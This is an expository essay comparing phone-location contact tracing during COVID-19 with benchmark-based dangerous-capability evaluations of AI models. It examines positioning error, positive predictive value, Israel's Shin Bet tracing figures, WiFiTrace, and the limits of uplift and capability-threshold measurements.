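# When a proxy does not measure the event of interest: phone location and infectious contact, benchmark scores and dangerous AI capabilities

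## Two events that are hard to observe, and what is measured in their place

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something hard or dangerous to observe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, software developers and some governments used a mobile phone's location as a proxy for whether its owner had been exposed to the virus. Companies that build large AI models now use scores on written questions and computer exercises as a proxy for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The *target event* is what a proxy stands for. In the pandemic it was an infectious exposure, meaning contact in which enough virus could pass from one person to another to cause infection, and with AI it is a model enabling serious harm.

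Researchers in the two fields do not seem to have compared their problems, so this comparison rests only on its own reasoning and may fail in places. It is worth trying because contact-tracing researchers had an obvious proxy, largely rejected it, and could later check a replacement against millions of cases, while people who test AI models have had far less to check against.

### Contact tracing and the exposure nobody sees

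Contact tracing is the search for people whom an infectious person may have infected, so that they can take a test and stay at home before they pass the disease on. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) calls it a long-standing method against diseases such as tuberculosis and Ebola. Tracers work mainly by talking to people. *Trust and Transparency in Contact Tracing Applications* (Hobson, Hind and colleagues, 2020) describes how trained tracers help a patient list the people he or she may have infected, warn each of them, and begin a new list for anyone who turns out to be infected too. The method is slow and depends on the patient's memory, and a patient cannot name the strangers in a railway carriage. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have needed about 100,000 additional tracers, which explains much of the interest in having phones do part of the job.

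A contact tracer wants to find the exposure, but nobody can see the virus pass between people, and the person shedding it often feels well. ECDC's *Contact tracing* (2020), the guidance of the European Union's disease-control agency, said that most transmission by people with symptoms happens between two days before and two days after the symptoms begin, and cited an estimate that 31% of infected people never develop symptoms. By the time a test comes back positive, the exposure is several days in the past. If one of the patient's contacts later tests positive too, the result shows that the contact was infected but not who infected them.

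Even virus genomes only partly show who infected whom. *Quantifying the value of viral genomics when inferring who infected whom*, a study of the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, compared genetic sequences from 86 cases that contact tracers had sorted into eight chains of transmission. The sequences mostly agreed with the tracers but disproved a number of their links. On their own, the sequences could not establish that one patient had infected another directly, or which of the two had been infected first. *Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak* found genetic signs of 105 links that the initial tracing had missed. Further investigation found supporting evidence for 18 of them, such as a shared household or workplace. A contact tracer's list is therefore also an inference, not a gold standard for judging phone data.

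To get round this, health authorities use a working definition of close contact, which is already a proxy for exposure before any phone data are used. In 2020 ECDC counted as a close contact anyone who had spent more than 15 minutes in a day face to face with a patient within two metres, or more than 15 minutes with a patient in a closed environment such as a classroom or hospital waiting room, at any distance. ECDC described the time limit as "arbitrarily selected for practical purposes".

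### From a phone's location to an infection

A system that warns people on the strength of phone location depends on a chain of inferences:

phone location → distance between people → exposure → infection

Inferring the distance between two people from their phones' locations is harder than it looks. As Hobson and colleagues explain, the software searches for two phones whose coordinates stay within a set distance, say six or ten feet, for a set period, say 15 minutes. Satellite positioning is less accurate inside buildings, where measuring distance matters most. The method also works only if each phone is with its owner, since a phone left on a train will keep recording false contacts after its owner has gone home.

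Even when the measured distance is correct, the two people may be sitting on either side of a wall. *Effectiveness modelling of digital contact-tracing solutions for tackling the COVID-19 pandemic* lists this among the causes of false positives, since a thin partition may stop the virus but hardly weaken a radio signal. Ventilation and masks also affect the chance of infection, and neither appears in the data. There can be false negatives too, because people who share a badly ventilated room for an afternoon may be exposed from well beyond two metres. *Test, Trace, and Put on the Blockchain?* describes proximity and duration as an approximation of contact.

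Finally, exposure does not always lead to infection. Whether it does depends on the exposed person's immunity, the length of the meeting, the stage of the patient's illness, and chance. A public-health officer may reasonably want to find even the exposed people who will never fall ill, because nobody can tell in advance who they are. A warning followed by a negative test is therefore not necessarily mistaken.

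### Testing a model for an act that nobody may perform

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable serious harm. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in the same way for every model. In other evaluations, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or volunteers attempt a task with its assistance. Developers run many of these tests themselves, but they also rely increasingly on outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model and little time with it.

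The direct test would be to give the model to a malicious person and see whether an attack followed. No evaluator can do that, and even a supervised rehearsal with a real pathogen would create the danger it was meant to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers have to use safe tasks that approximate the dangerous one, and they warn that performance on them does not always predict what happens outside the study.

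They also argue for measuring *uplift*: how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already have, usually the internet alone. A model that recites a textbook may score well and add nothing, because the textbook is in the library. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio,

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

If 10% of volunteers complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the model, U is 3. If nobody can complete it without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, though few people would find them equally worrying, so reports of U need to include the underlying rates.

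From test to catastrophe there is again a chain:

answers on a benchmark → a person's performance with the model's help → end-to-end success → harm

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) draws much the same distinctions, separating multiple-choice questions about virology from help with a written plan, and both from help to someone working in a laboratory. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models; an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind them.)

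A model's good answers may not help a person perform well, because the person has to ask the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report it published with those models in September, describes an example. Experts and other testers who tried to plan biological attacks with the model found errors of scale and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users tended to carry such errors forward unless they knew how to challenge the model, in which case they tended to catch them. For this risk, developers worry most about people with only basic training, who are the least equipped to catch these errors.

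Doing well on one step is also not the same as end-to-end success, which means completing every step. If a project had ten steps and a novice had a 90% chance at each, with no second tries, the chance of finishing would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. That figure may be too low, because real projects allow second tries, or too high, because real steps also need materials and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. For harm to follow, a person who could succeed must also want to, and must keep at it without getting caught.

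All of those breaks make the score overstate the danger, but others make the score understate it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. The low score had reflected the testers' methods as much as the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but can never establish the upper limit.

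### What developers do with the scores

Developers use the scores when deciding whether to release a model. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards needed, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Such commitments have begun to gain legal backing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ties the company's practices to a Californian statute on frontier AI and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

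The same Anthropic system card shows how test scores feed into a decision. One threshold concerns whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, and Anthropic treats anything over 0.80 as notable. Taking these scores with its other evidence, the company judged that the model "may cross" the threshold and treated it as having done so. The safeguards include automatic filters that screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic still sells its models this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms, Fable for everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos for organisations that apply for access.

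Much of this is decided under uncertainty. Anthropic first switched on the stronger protections, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people, though it had not shown that the model would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) page reports similar trouble with a different threshold, for AI that automates AI research, where ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

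### Counting the errors

A small table with invented figures helps show what "misleading" means. Suppose that 1,000 people carry a tracing app, 10 of them have truly been exposed, and the app flags 80 people.

| | Truly exposed | Not exposed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 918 | 920 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true target events that the proxy flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases in which the target event occurred, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The other 72 warnings are *false alerts*. The app classified 926 of 1,000 people correctly, but nine in ten of the people it warns have no reason to stay at home.

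The positive predictive value is low mostly because exposure is rare. If 100 of the 1,000 people had been exposed and the app made errors at the same rates, it would flag 80 of them along with about 65 others, and its positive predictive value would rise to about 55%. An app could also achieve perfect sensitivity by warning all 1,000 people, but 990 of its warnings would be false. WHO describes the same trade-off in defining a contact. A broad definition catches nearly everyone who is infected but requires monitoring many who are not, while a narrow one misses some infected people.

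Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, studied warnings from the official app in England and Wales, which estimated closeness from Bluetooth signals and did not use location. After 7 million warnings, 240,000 people reported a positive test, or about 3.4%. This figure differs from the app's positive predictive value because many infected users never took a test or never reported one, some had caught the virus elsewhere, and some users who stayed well had still been exposed. Reported infection is therefore also a proxy, though a much better one than most fields have.

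Nobody can fill in the table for AI models. Each row would count models instead of people, there are few models, and there is no agreement on which ones truly enable serious harm. Acting on a warning about a model also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. A tracing app sends its warning after the exposure, so the person's later test still helps show whether it was correct. But when a developer adds safeguards before release and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

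The two errors also do unequal harm. A false alert in 2020 could mean 14 days of quarantine for a healthy person, and an overcautious filter blocks a legitimate biologist. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a model that would enable a malicious user to cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, and would design studies accordingly. That seems right for the gravest harms, though it is an argument about how to act on a poor measurement and does not make the measurement better.

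In both fields, the questions are when a proxy misleads, in which direction, and how anyone would know. The error can go either way. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly reached the top of the published biology benchmarks, but that these benchmarks nearly always leave out complications of real work, so it is hard to be certain what the high scores imply. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model does in use, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and run them on small budgets over short periods. Phone location data can also err in both directions, by placing two people together who never met or by missing two who did.

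## Why phone location cannot identify a close contact

The ECDC and the US CDC both set the distance for close contact at about two metres. A phone's location history records only positions, so software has to calculate the distance between two people from the estimated positions of their phones. On an ordinary phone, the error in each estimate is usually larger than two metres.

Stanley and Granick (2020) raised this objection in *The Limits of Location Tracking in an Epidemic*, while governments were still deciding what to build. They were writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against government surveillance and was not a neutral party. But they had asked engineers and executives at several of the largest American companies that hold location data, who generally said the data could not show who had been in contact with whom. Most of their figures also agree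 fairly well with other researchers' measurements.

### From radio signals to a position

In satellite positioning, each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the phone multiplies the signal's delay by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. One distance places the phone somewhere on a sphere around the satellite, and further distances narrow this down to a point. The phone needs at least four satellites because it must solve for its own clock error as well as three coordinates. A timing error of ten billionths of a second changes the measured distance by three metres. Buildings and trees weaken the signal, and a signal that bounces off a wall takes a longer path, which makes the satellite seem farther away than it is.

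According to *GPS Accuracy*, the US government's public guide, a phone is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under an open sky and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. In *Accuracy evaluation of smartphone-based GNSS position and speed tracking* (Petrella, Ellenberger and Gilgien, 2025), two skiers carried several phones and a professional receiver down Swiss pistes. The median error was about 4 metres for expensive phones and 6 to 7 metres for cheap ones, though a few readings were off by more than 100 metres. Phones are less accurate in towns. *Smartphone GPS accuracy study in an urban environment* (Merry and Bettinger, 2019) used nearly a thousand readings, taken over the seasons with an iPhone 6 at six surveyed markers on a university campus, among trees and buildings of two to four storeys. The average error was 7 to 13 metres.

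Stanley and Granick put the accuracy of GPS under an open sky at 5 to 20 metres, which looks slightly pessimistic for open ground and about right for a town. A modern phone can often get a satellite fix inside a building, despite their claim that GPS does not work indoors, but the fix is less accurate than it would be in the street. Most contact happens indoors, where Americans spend 87% of their time, according to an estimate cited in *Digital Contact Tracing and Surveillance* (Nelson and Kedron, 2020), the report of a panel of geographers.

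Cell-tower records are far coarser. Whenever a phone connects to a tower, the network operator stores a time-stamped record, which shows roughly where the phone was because the operator knows the tower's location. According to Stanley and Granick, a record from a rural area may only place the phone within several square miles. Nelson and Kedron put the error at one to five kilometres, which is so large that it hardly matters whether the phone is indoors or outdoors. China reportedly considered using these records in its COVID-19 response and found that they produced too many false positives and wasted staff time.

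Inside buildings, phones rely heavily on Wi-Fi to find their position. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) describes how Apple and Google keep databases of the locations of hundreds of millions of routers, compiled from reports by passing phones. To find its position, a phone sends the identifiers of nearby routers to one of these services. Google's service takes at least two identifiers, with their signal strengths, and returns the phone's position. Apple's service returns the locations of those routers and up to 400 others nearby, and the phone calculates its own position.

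The weak point is signal strength, because a wall or a human body weakens a signal just as distance does. Engineers can get round this by surveying a building in advance and recording which signals reach which spot, but somebody has to do the survey and repeat it when the routers move. A newer method times the signal to the router and back:

t = 2d/c + p

A phone can estimate its distance from a Wi-Fi router by timing a signal's round trip and subtracting the time the router takes to reply. Each metre of distance adds less than seven billionths of a second to the round trip, while the router takes around ten millionths of a second to reply, so a 1% error in the reply time shifts the estimated distance by about 15 metres. The correction for this delay also varies between makes of phone and router. *Crowdsourcing Ubiquitous Indoor Localization with Non-Cooperative Wi-Fi Ranging* (Sie, Fan and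 colleagues, 2025) also found that two large walls between phone and router made the measured time consistently too long.

Sie and colleagues compared several systems in four campus buildings. The iPhone's location service had a median error of 13.8 metres. Android's had a median error of 6.7 metres in buildings whose routers supported the timing method. The researchers' experimental system, which ran on purpose-built equipment imitating a phone's sensors, had a median error of 3.1 metres. These errors are much smaller than the 74 metres that Zandbergen measured for Wi-Fi positioning on the iPhone 3G in *Accuracy of iPhone Locations*, but they are still much too large for a two-metre rule.

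A university or company can also look up which router each phone connected to, without calculating the phone's position. *Digital Contact Tracing* (Trivedi and Vasisht, 2020) lists the advantages of this method, which needs no app and uses records that most large organisations already keep. However, it locates a phone only to within the router's range, which is tens of metres, so two people in different rooms count as contacts if their phones are using the same router.

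### The same spot on a different floor

Satellite positioning is less accurate for height than for horizontal position. All the satellites in view are above the phone, so vertical errors do not balance out as errors from satellites to the east and west do. Nelson and Kedron give a vertical accuracy of around 20 metres. A storey is about three metres high, so two people whose phones report the same coordinates could be six floors apart.

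American emergency services have been trying to solve this problem for years, because an ambulance crew needs to know which floor to go to. The FCC, the US communications regulator, requires mobile operators to give a caller's height to within three metres for 80% of calls from suitable phones. An error of three metres is enough to put the caller on the floor above or below. RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* reports tests in which one company's system came within 1.8 metres on 80% of calls, and another's within 4.8 metres. In actual use, however, the height information reaching emergency call centres was "frequently not actionable", the FCC conceded in its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), because it was too imprecise or in a hard-to-use format. Operators send the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, and few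 call centres can convert that into a floor number.

The emergency standard for horizontal position is even looser. The FCC's rules (Federal Register, 2015) require a position within 50 metres, or a street address with a room or flat number, for a rising share of calls. A crew that arrives within 50 metres of a caller can look around and ask, but a contact tracer working from last week's location data cannot, because the people who were there have left.

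### What a few metres of error do to a list of contacts

Robinson and Waldo (2020), in *Technical Difficulties of Contact Tracing*, compared the 7 to 13 metre accuracy of urban GPS with the two metres that tracers need. They concluded that phones were two to three times too inaccurate, but their figures imply about four to six times. Even that understates the problem, because the number of people inside a circle grows with the square of its radius.

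A worked example shows the effect. Suppose that a phone's estimated position misses the true one by a random amount north or south and by an independent random amount east or west, each following a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. Two people are standing together, so the true distance between them is practically nil and the measured distance comes entirely from the errors of the two phones. If those errors are independent, their difference has a variance of s² + s² = 2s² on each axis. The probability that the measured distance is r or less is then

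P = 1 − exp(−r²/(4s²))

If s is 5 metres, the median error is about 5.9 metres, which is between the errors of the expensive and cheap phones on the ski slopes and smaller than the iPhone's on the Georgia campus. With r = 2 metres, P = 1 − exp(−0.04), or about 4%. An app that looks for phones measured within two metres of each other would miss about 96 of every 100 pairs of people who are standing together.

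Searching a wider circle catches more true contacts but also flags many more people who were not close. Catching 90% of the pairs requires r = 2s√(ln 10), which is about 15.2 metres, and a circle of that radius has nearly 58 times the area of a two-metre one. In a public square with one person for every 10 square metres, the app would flag about 72 people around each patient, of whom only about one would have been within two metres. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are true contacts, is 0.9 × 2²/15.2², or about 1.6%.

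| Search radius r | Share of true contacts caught | People flagged for each true contact present | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 m | 4% | 1 | 3.9% |
| 5 m | 22% | 6 | 3.5% |
| 10 m | 63% | 25 | 2.5% |
| 15.2 m | 90% | 58 | 1.6% |
| 20 m | 98% | 100 | 1.0% |

No choice of the radius r makes the app accurate. However small r is, the positive predictive value never rises above 4%, because a phone that appears to be in exactly the same place as the patient's could easily belong to someone several metres away.

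If the patient is in a ten-storey building with equally busy floors and the app does not distinguish between floors, it flags ten times as many people but finds no additional contacts. Positive predictive value falls to about 0.16%.

*A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) treats false positives as a minor problem because they only lead to additional tests, whereas a false negative misses a contact. That is reasonable when false positives are few, but at these rates a health service would test more than 60 people to find one who had been within two metres of a patient, and most of those contacts would not have caught the virus. Stanley and Granick were concerned with a more serious consequence, the quarantine of people such as a nurse who might not have been exposed at all.

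Some of the example's assumptions understate how well the app would perform. Two phones side by side receive signals from the same satellites and some of the same reflections, so their errors may partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share of such pairs measured within two metres doubles to about 8%, and the positive predictive value of a search that catches 90% of close contacts doubles to about 3%. People also gather in groups. If the patient in the square is sitting with three friends, the app will probably find them, but it will include them in a list of about 75 names.

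The example also uses a single reading, while a contact lasts 15 minutes or more. A better app would average many readings and drop people who were only walking past. Averaging removes errors that change from one moment to the next, but it does little about a reflection from a nearby building, which shifts every reading in the same direction while the phone stays still. Sie and colleagues point out that even routers with built-in GPS, which never move and can average readings indefinitely, get wrong positions for this reason.

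Other assumptions favour the app. Real errors are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts, as the readings of over 100 metres on the ski slopes show. An s of 5 metres is also optimistic indoors, where accuracy matters most. If the errors of the iPhone's indoor service followed the same kind of bell curve, their median would imply an s of about 12 metres. Catching 90% of pairs would then take a radius of about 35 metres, and roughly 3 in 1,000 of the people flagged on a single floor would be true contacts. Even with the experimental system's 3.1 metres, only about 6 in 100 would be. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make ordinary phone location produce a usable list of close contacts.

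Calculating the distance between two people from their separate positions is also inefficient. *Packet Reception Probability* (2023) points out that the software must estimate four unknowns, two coordinates for each phone, to obtain one distance, and that an error in one person's position distorts the calculated distance from that person to everyone else. Nelson and Kedron make a related distinction between absolute location, which is where a person is on the globe, and relative location, which is where a person is in relation to someone else. Contact tracing mostly needs relative location, which is why many developers turned to Bluetooth signals between phones.

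### Coarse measurement and a missing condition

Better sensors would reduce all the errors in the worked example. But Stanley and Granick argued that even with perfectly accurate location data, an automated system could not reliably tell whether two people were in danger of passing on an infection. A bank teller may spend the day within two metres of customers but behind a plexiglass screen. Two neighbours may be close together but separated by the wall between their flats.

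Phone location has two faults, and they need different remedies. *Coarse measurement* means that the proxy measures a relevant quantity, here distance, with too much error. A *missing condition* means that the target event also depends on something the proxy does not measure, such as whether air can pass between the two people. To tell which fault caused a false alert, one can ask whether the alert would still have gone out if the measurement had no error.

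Suppose that one evening 100 pairs of people in a block of flats are within two metres of each other, 40 pairs in the same room and 60 on opposite sides of a wall. A system that knew everyone's exact position would flag all 100 pairs, and 60 of those flags would be false. Phones accurate only to 5 metres, as in the worked example, would add many more false flags for people further down the corridor. Better sensors would remove those extra flags but none of the 60 between people separated by a wall.

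It is not always clear whether more accurate location data would have prevented a quarantine. Stanley and Granick mention a woman whom Israel's phone-tracking system sent into quarantine after she waved to her infected boyfriend from outside his building. A more accurate position would have cleared her if she was ten metres away, but not if she was at his ground-floor window.

Engineers have made progress in reducing location error. *Indoor Positioning with Wi-Fi Location* (2025), a survey of the timing method, describes one system that reduced the error indoors to half a metre and another with errors of about a metre across several floors. If s were 0.5 metres, then by the formula the measured positions would be within two metres of each other for 98% of pairs who are standing together, and most of the false alerts in the public square would disappear. But such results tend to come from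 buildings with suitable equipment, and only some phones and routers support the method.

When location data leaves out a condition that affects infection, we need a new kind of data to detect it. A floor plan combined with precise positions would show that two neighbours were in separate flats. It would not show a screen that a bank may have put up in front of a teller in March 2020, an open window, or whether anyone was wearing a mask.

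Stanley and Granick considered a system that took into account circumstances such as screens and ventilation, along with the length of the contact and the number of days since the patient's infection. They dismissed it, writing that its guesses would "inevitably be highly unreliable" because human life is messy. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they offered little evidence for it and treated easy and hard conditions alike. A phone can record how long a contact lasted, and a patient can usually say when the symptoms began. Stanley and Granick were probably right about harder conditions, such as screens and ventilation.

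A missing condition can also hide a true exposure, since people in a poorly ventilated room can infect one another from well beyond two metres. ECDC's rule for closed spaces allows for this by setting no distance, but the tracer must know which room each person was in, and a location error of even three metres can put someone in the room next door. Nelson and Kedron add that linking people in different rooms may or may not be a mistake, depending on how the disease spreads. The link is a false positive if the disease spreads through close conversation, but if ventilation carries the virus around the building, people in separate rooms may have exposed one another.

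Stanley and Granick thought location data was more useful for prompting a patient's memory than for automatically listing his contacts. A phone record showing that he was at the bank on Tuesday can help him remember the visit even if it isn't accurate to two metres, and he can tell the tracer that a screen separated him from the teller.

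## Location tracing in use, and the case for it

Israel's government ordered people into quarantine based on phone location, and officials published enough figures for outsiders to judge the results. The domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had collected telephone records, including the location of every phone, for nearly two decades to fight terrorism. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) describes how the Health Ministry asked for the Shin Bet's help with a single patient on 9 March 2020. The service replied with a list of the places where the patient had stayed and the people who had been close by. It traced patients' contacts nationally from 17 March to 8 June, and again from 1 July, as a second wave of infections began.

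Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021) reports that the ministry sent the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number and contact details, and that the service then searched two weeks of records for phones that had been within two metres of the patient's for more than 15 minutes. The owners of those phones received an order to quarantine. Ordinary phone location data cannot show whether two phones were within two metres of each other, so the service presumably applied a looser test than officials described, but its methods are secret.

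### How many of the flagged people were infected

Israel's State Comptroller, the government's auditor, reviewed the results in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had traced the contacts of 43,250 patients and flagged 499,577 people, between 11 and 12 per patient. Of those flagged, 17,719 (about 3.5%) tested positive. The service later told the Comptroller that the rate had risen to 4.6%, and the ministry calculated 7.3% for the second round after adjusting for relatives and duplicates. Of the contacts that tracers found by questioning patients, about 24% tested positive.

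The gap is too wide to be explained by exposed people who never catch the virus, because they lower both rates. Part of it may arise because the two methods find different kinds of people. A patient asked for names will start with the people at home, who are the most likely to be infected.

A rate of 3.5% is still well above chance. By early August the ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, about 0.7% of Israel's nine million people. Someone the service flagged was therefore about five times as likely to test positive as an Israeli picked at random, although some of that difference comes from relatives too. The rate also seems to have depended on how crowded public places were. Ynet News' *Shin Bet coronavirus tracking* reports that about 7% of those who received messages in the first round had tested positive by 29 April, when restrictions were keeping many Israelis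 away from strangers.

The system's sensitivity was modest. It flagged almost 30% of all confirmed patients before they were diagnosed or at some point in the tracing. According to the Shin Bet, it flagged 40% to 60% of patients who were not related to another patient.

Appeals provide a second measure of error. According to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*, 70,949 people received messages in the first week of the July round. About a third of them appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those, or close to 12,000 people. *Digital Contact Tracing and the Coronavirus* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) treats this as a false-positive rate of 16% to 20%. This is probably a minimum, because nobody checked the people who did not appeal. People had good grounds for an appeal if they had spent the day alone at home, but not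 if they had been in a supermarket and could not know who had been standing nearby.

Some false alerts went to people who had been near a patient, like the woman who waved to her boyfriend from outside his building. Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) describes a man who said he was asleep at home on the night he had supposedly spent in a patient's room, and another plaintiff who lived in London. A location error of a few metres can't explain the London case. The likelier cause is a phone registered to one person and carried by another, and the Comptroller asked testing staff to make sure they had the number each patient had been using.

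Later official figures are more favourable to the Shin Bet. According to Israel Hayom, the ministry counted 950,000 people quarantined through phone tracking in the second half of 2020, of whom 46,000 (4.8%) were infected, and about 900,000 quarantined through ordinary tracing, of whom 63,000 (7%) were infected. This gap is much narrower than the one the Comptroller found. Shwartz Altshuler disputed the count and estimated that at least 100,000 people had been quarantined wrongly. A Supreme Court judge put the number of unnecessary quarantines at around 400,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*.

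The official counts are also hard to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens* reports that Shin Bet, in its reply to the Comptroller, credited phone tracking with locating 59,326 infected people by October. That is more than the ministry's 46,000 for July to December and the 5,516 from the spring combined, so the two agencies were probably counting different things. Interviews had a higher yield than phone tracking in both the Comptroller's figures and the ministry's.

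### Other governments' systems

Israel also had a voluntary app, HaMagen ("the Shield"), which compared a phone's own location history with the routes of confirmed patients. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz blame its early false reports on imprecise location data and mistakes in entering patients' details. The app had about 900,000 users by August 2020, but in one week 71,600 people downloaded it and 74,000 removed it.

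There is much less evidence from China, since Stanley and Granick gave no figures for the reported trial of cell-tower records. They thought more highly of the printed codes that Chinese residents had to scan with their phones in taxis and at the entrances to buildings, buses and subway stations. A scan shows which door somebody came through, so software doesn't have to estimate their position. New Zealand's voluntary app worked the same way.

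By August 2020, according to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, Utah and Rhode Island had chosen apps that combined location with Bluetooth, and South Dakota had one that tracked location. Seventeen other U.S. states had decided against tracing technology because they considered it inefficient, and preferred to hire more tracers. These decisions reflect what officials expected of the apps, so they aren't evidence of how accurate the apps were.

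### When the room matters more than the distance

The best argument for location tracing is that the virus may spread through the air in a room. *WiFiTrace* (Trivedi, Zakaria and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the virus remained viable in the air for three hours. In a closed room, it may therefore reach people at the far end or someone who arrives after the patient has left. A system that looks only for phones close together at the same moment would miss these people, but a record of who was in the room, and when, could include them.

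How much this matters depends on the risk to people farther away. Suppose a patient spends an evening in a room with 40 others, four of them within two metres, and each of the four has a 10% chance of infection. The table uses invented risks for the other 36 and compares a rule that flags only the nearest four with one that flags the whole room.

| Risk to each person farther away | Infections expected | Share of infections among the nearest four | Infected share of people flagged, two-metre rule | Infected share of people flagged, whole-room rule |
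|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.40 | 100% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.76 | 53% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 2.20 | 18% | 10% | 5.5% |

If people more than two metres away face no risk, flagging the whole room adds 36 names without finding any more infections. If their risk is 5%, a two-metre rule misses more than four-fifths of the infections, even with perfect measurements. The real risk varies with ventilation, length of stay and other factors. The three-hour finding shows that infection across a room is possible, but not how often it happens.

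The argument also applies only to people who share the same air, so it does not justify flagging everyone in a patient's building.

### WiFiTrace

Trivedi and colleagues designed WiFiTrace to trace people across a university campus by the Wi-Fi routers, or access points, that their phones connect to. A large campus has thousands of access points. Each time a phone joins or leaves one, the network logs the time, the access point, the device's identifier and the type of event. WiFiTrace pairs these entries into sessions. The university knows the building, floor and room of every access point, so a day's sessions show roughly where the phone's owner went, including which floors.

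To trace a patient's contacts, a health official enters the patient's device, a range of dates and two thresholds. The first, τ, is the shortest session that counts, which removes places the patient only walked through. For each remaining session, lasting from t₁ to t₂, the software looks for other devices with a session on the same access point, from t₃ to t₄, and works out how long the two overlapped:

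overlap = min(t₂, t₄) − max(t₁, t₃)

A device goes on the list if the overlap is at least ω, the second threshold. If the patient was in a seminar room from 10:00 to 11:00 and another student was there from 10:40 to 11:30, they overlapped for 20 minutes. The student appears on the list if ω is 15 minutes but not if it is 30. Many people also connect a laptop, so the software counts only each person's device that moves most, usually the phone.

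The official receives one report of the places the patient visited and another of the people who were there, sorted by time spent with the patient. A tracer might start with the top 15 names, or leave out the cafeterias, which add many people.

To test the system, 18 volunteers kept diaries of their movements around campus for 37 days. When WiFiTrace placed a volunteer somewhere, it was right 93% of the time, and it found 94% of the places in the diaries. Nearly all the errors occurred when people moved quickly between places, and the system was correct for every stay longer than three minutes. In a separate trial, some phones joined an access point on the far side of a large open area, so the researchers proposed grouping neighbouring access points into zones.

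Those are good results, but they concern only whether a phone was near a particular access point. The diaries did not record the distance between people, and the researchers had no infections to compare with the lists. Neither campus had needed the system for an outbreak by May 2020, so the researchers picked 50 students and 50 staff at random and imagined that each had influenza, COVID-19 or measles.

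With both thresholds at 10 minutes, a student with influenza had about 500 contacts over two days, and one with measles had more than 800 over ten days. Raising both thresholds to 30 minutes cut these to about 300 and 400. Trivedi and colleagues accept that tracers could not follow up several hundred people for each patient by hand. Under lockdown, when the campus was nearly empty and tracing was easiest, each list fell to fewer than ten people.

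### GPS and Bluetooth on the same phones

Location data can also miss people who were together. *Comparing Contact Tracing Through Bluetooth and GPS Surveillance Data* (Qian, Cooke and colleagues, 2024) used records from three groups of 61, 74 and 88 participants at the University of Saskatchewan. In 2016, each participant's Android phone recorded both its location and nearby Bluetooth devices about every five minutes for roughly a month. Both records came from the same phones, so the real contacts were the same for each.

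Bluetooth recorded far more contacts than GPS, even though GPS had a slightly looser cut-off of 10 metres, against 8 for Bluetooth. Bluetooth found 37,804 contacts in the first group and GPS found 4,338. The counts were 34,400 and 6,784 in the second group, and 20,597 and 5,064 in the third.

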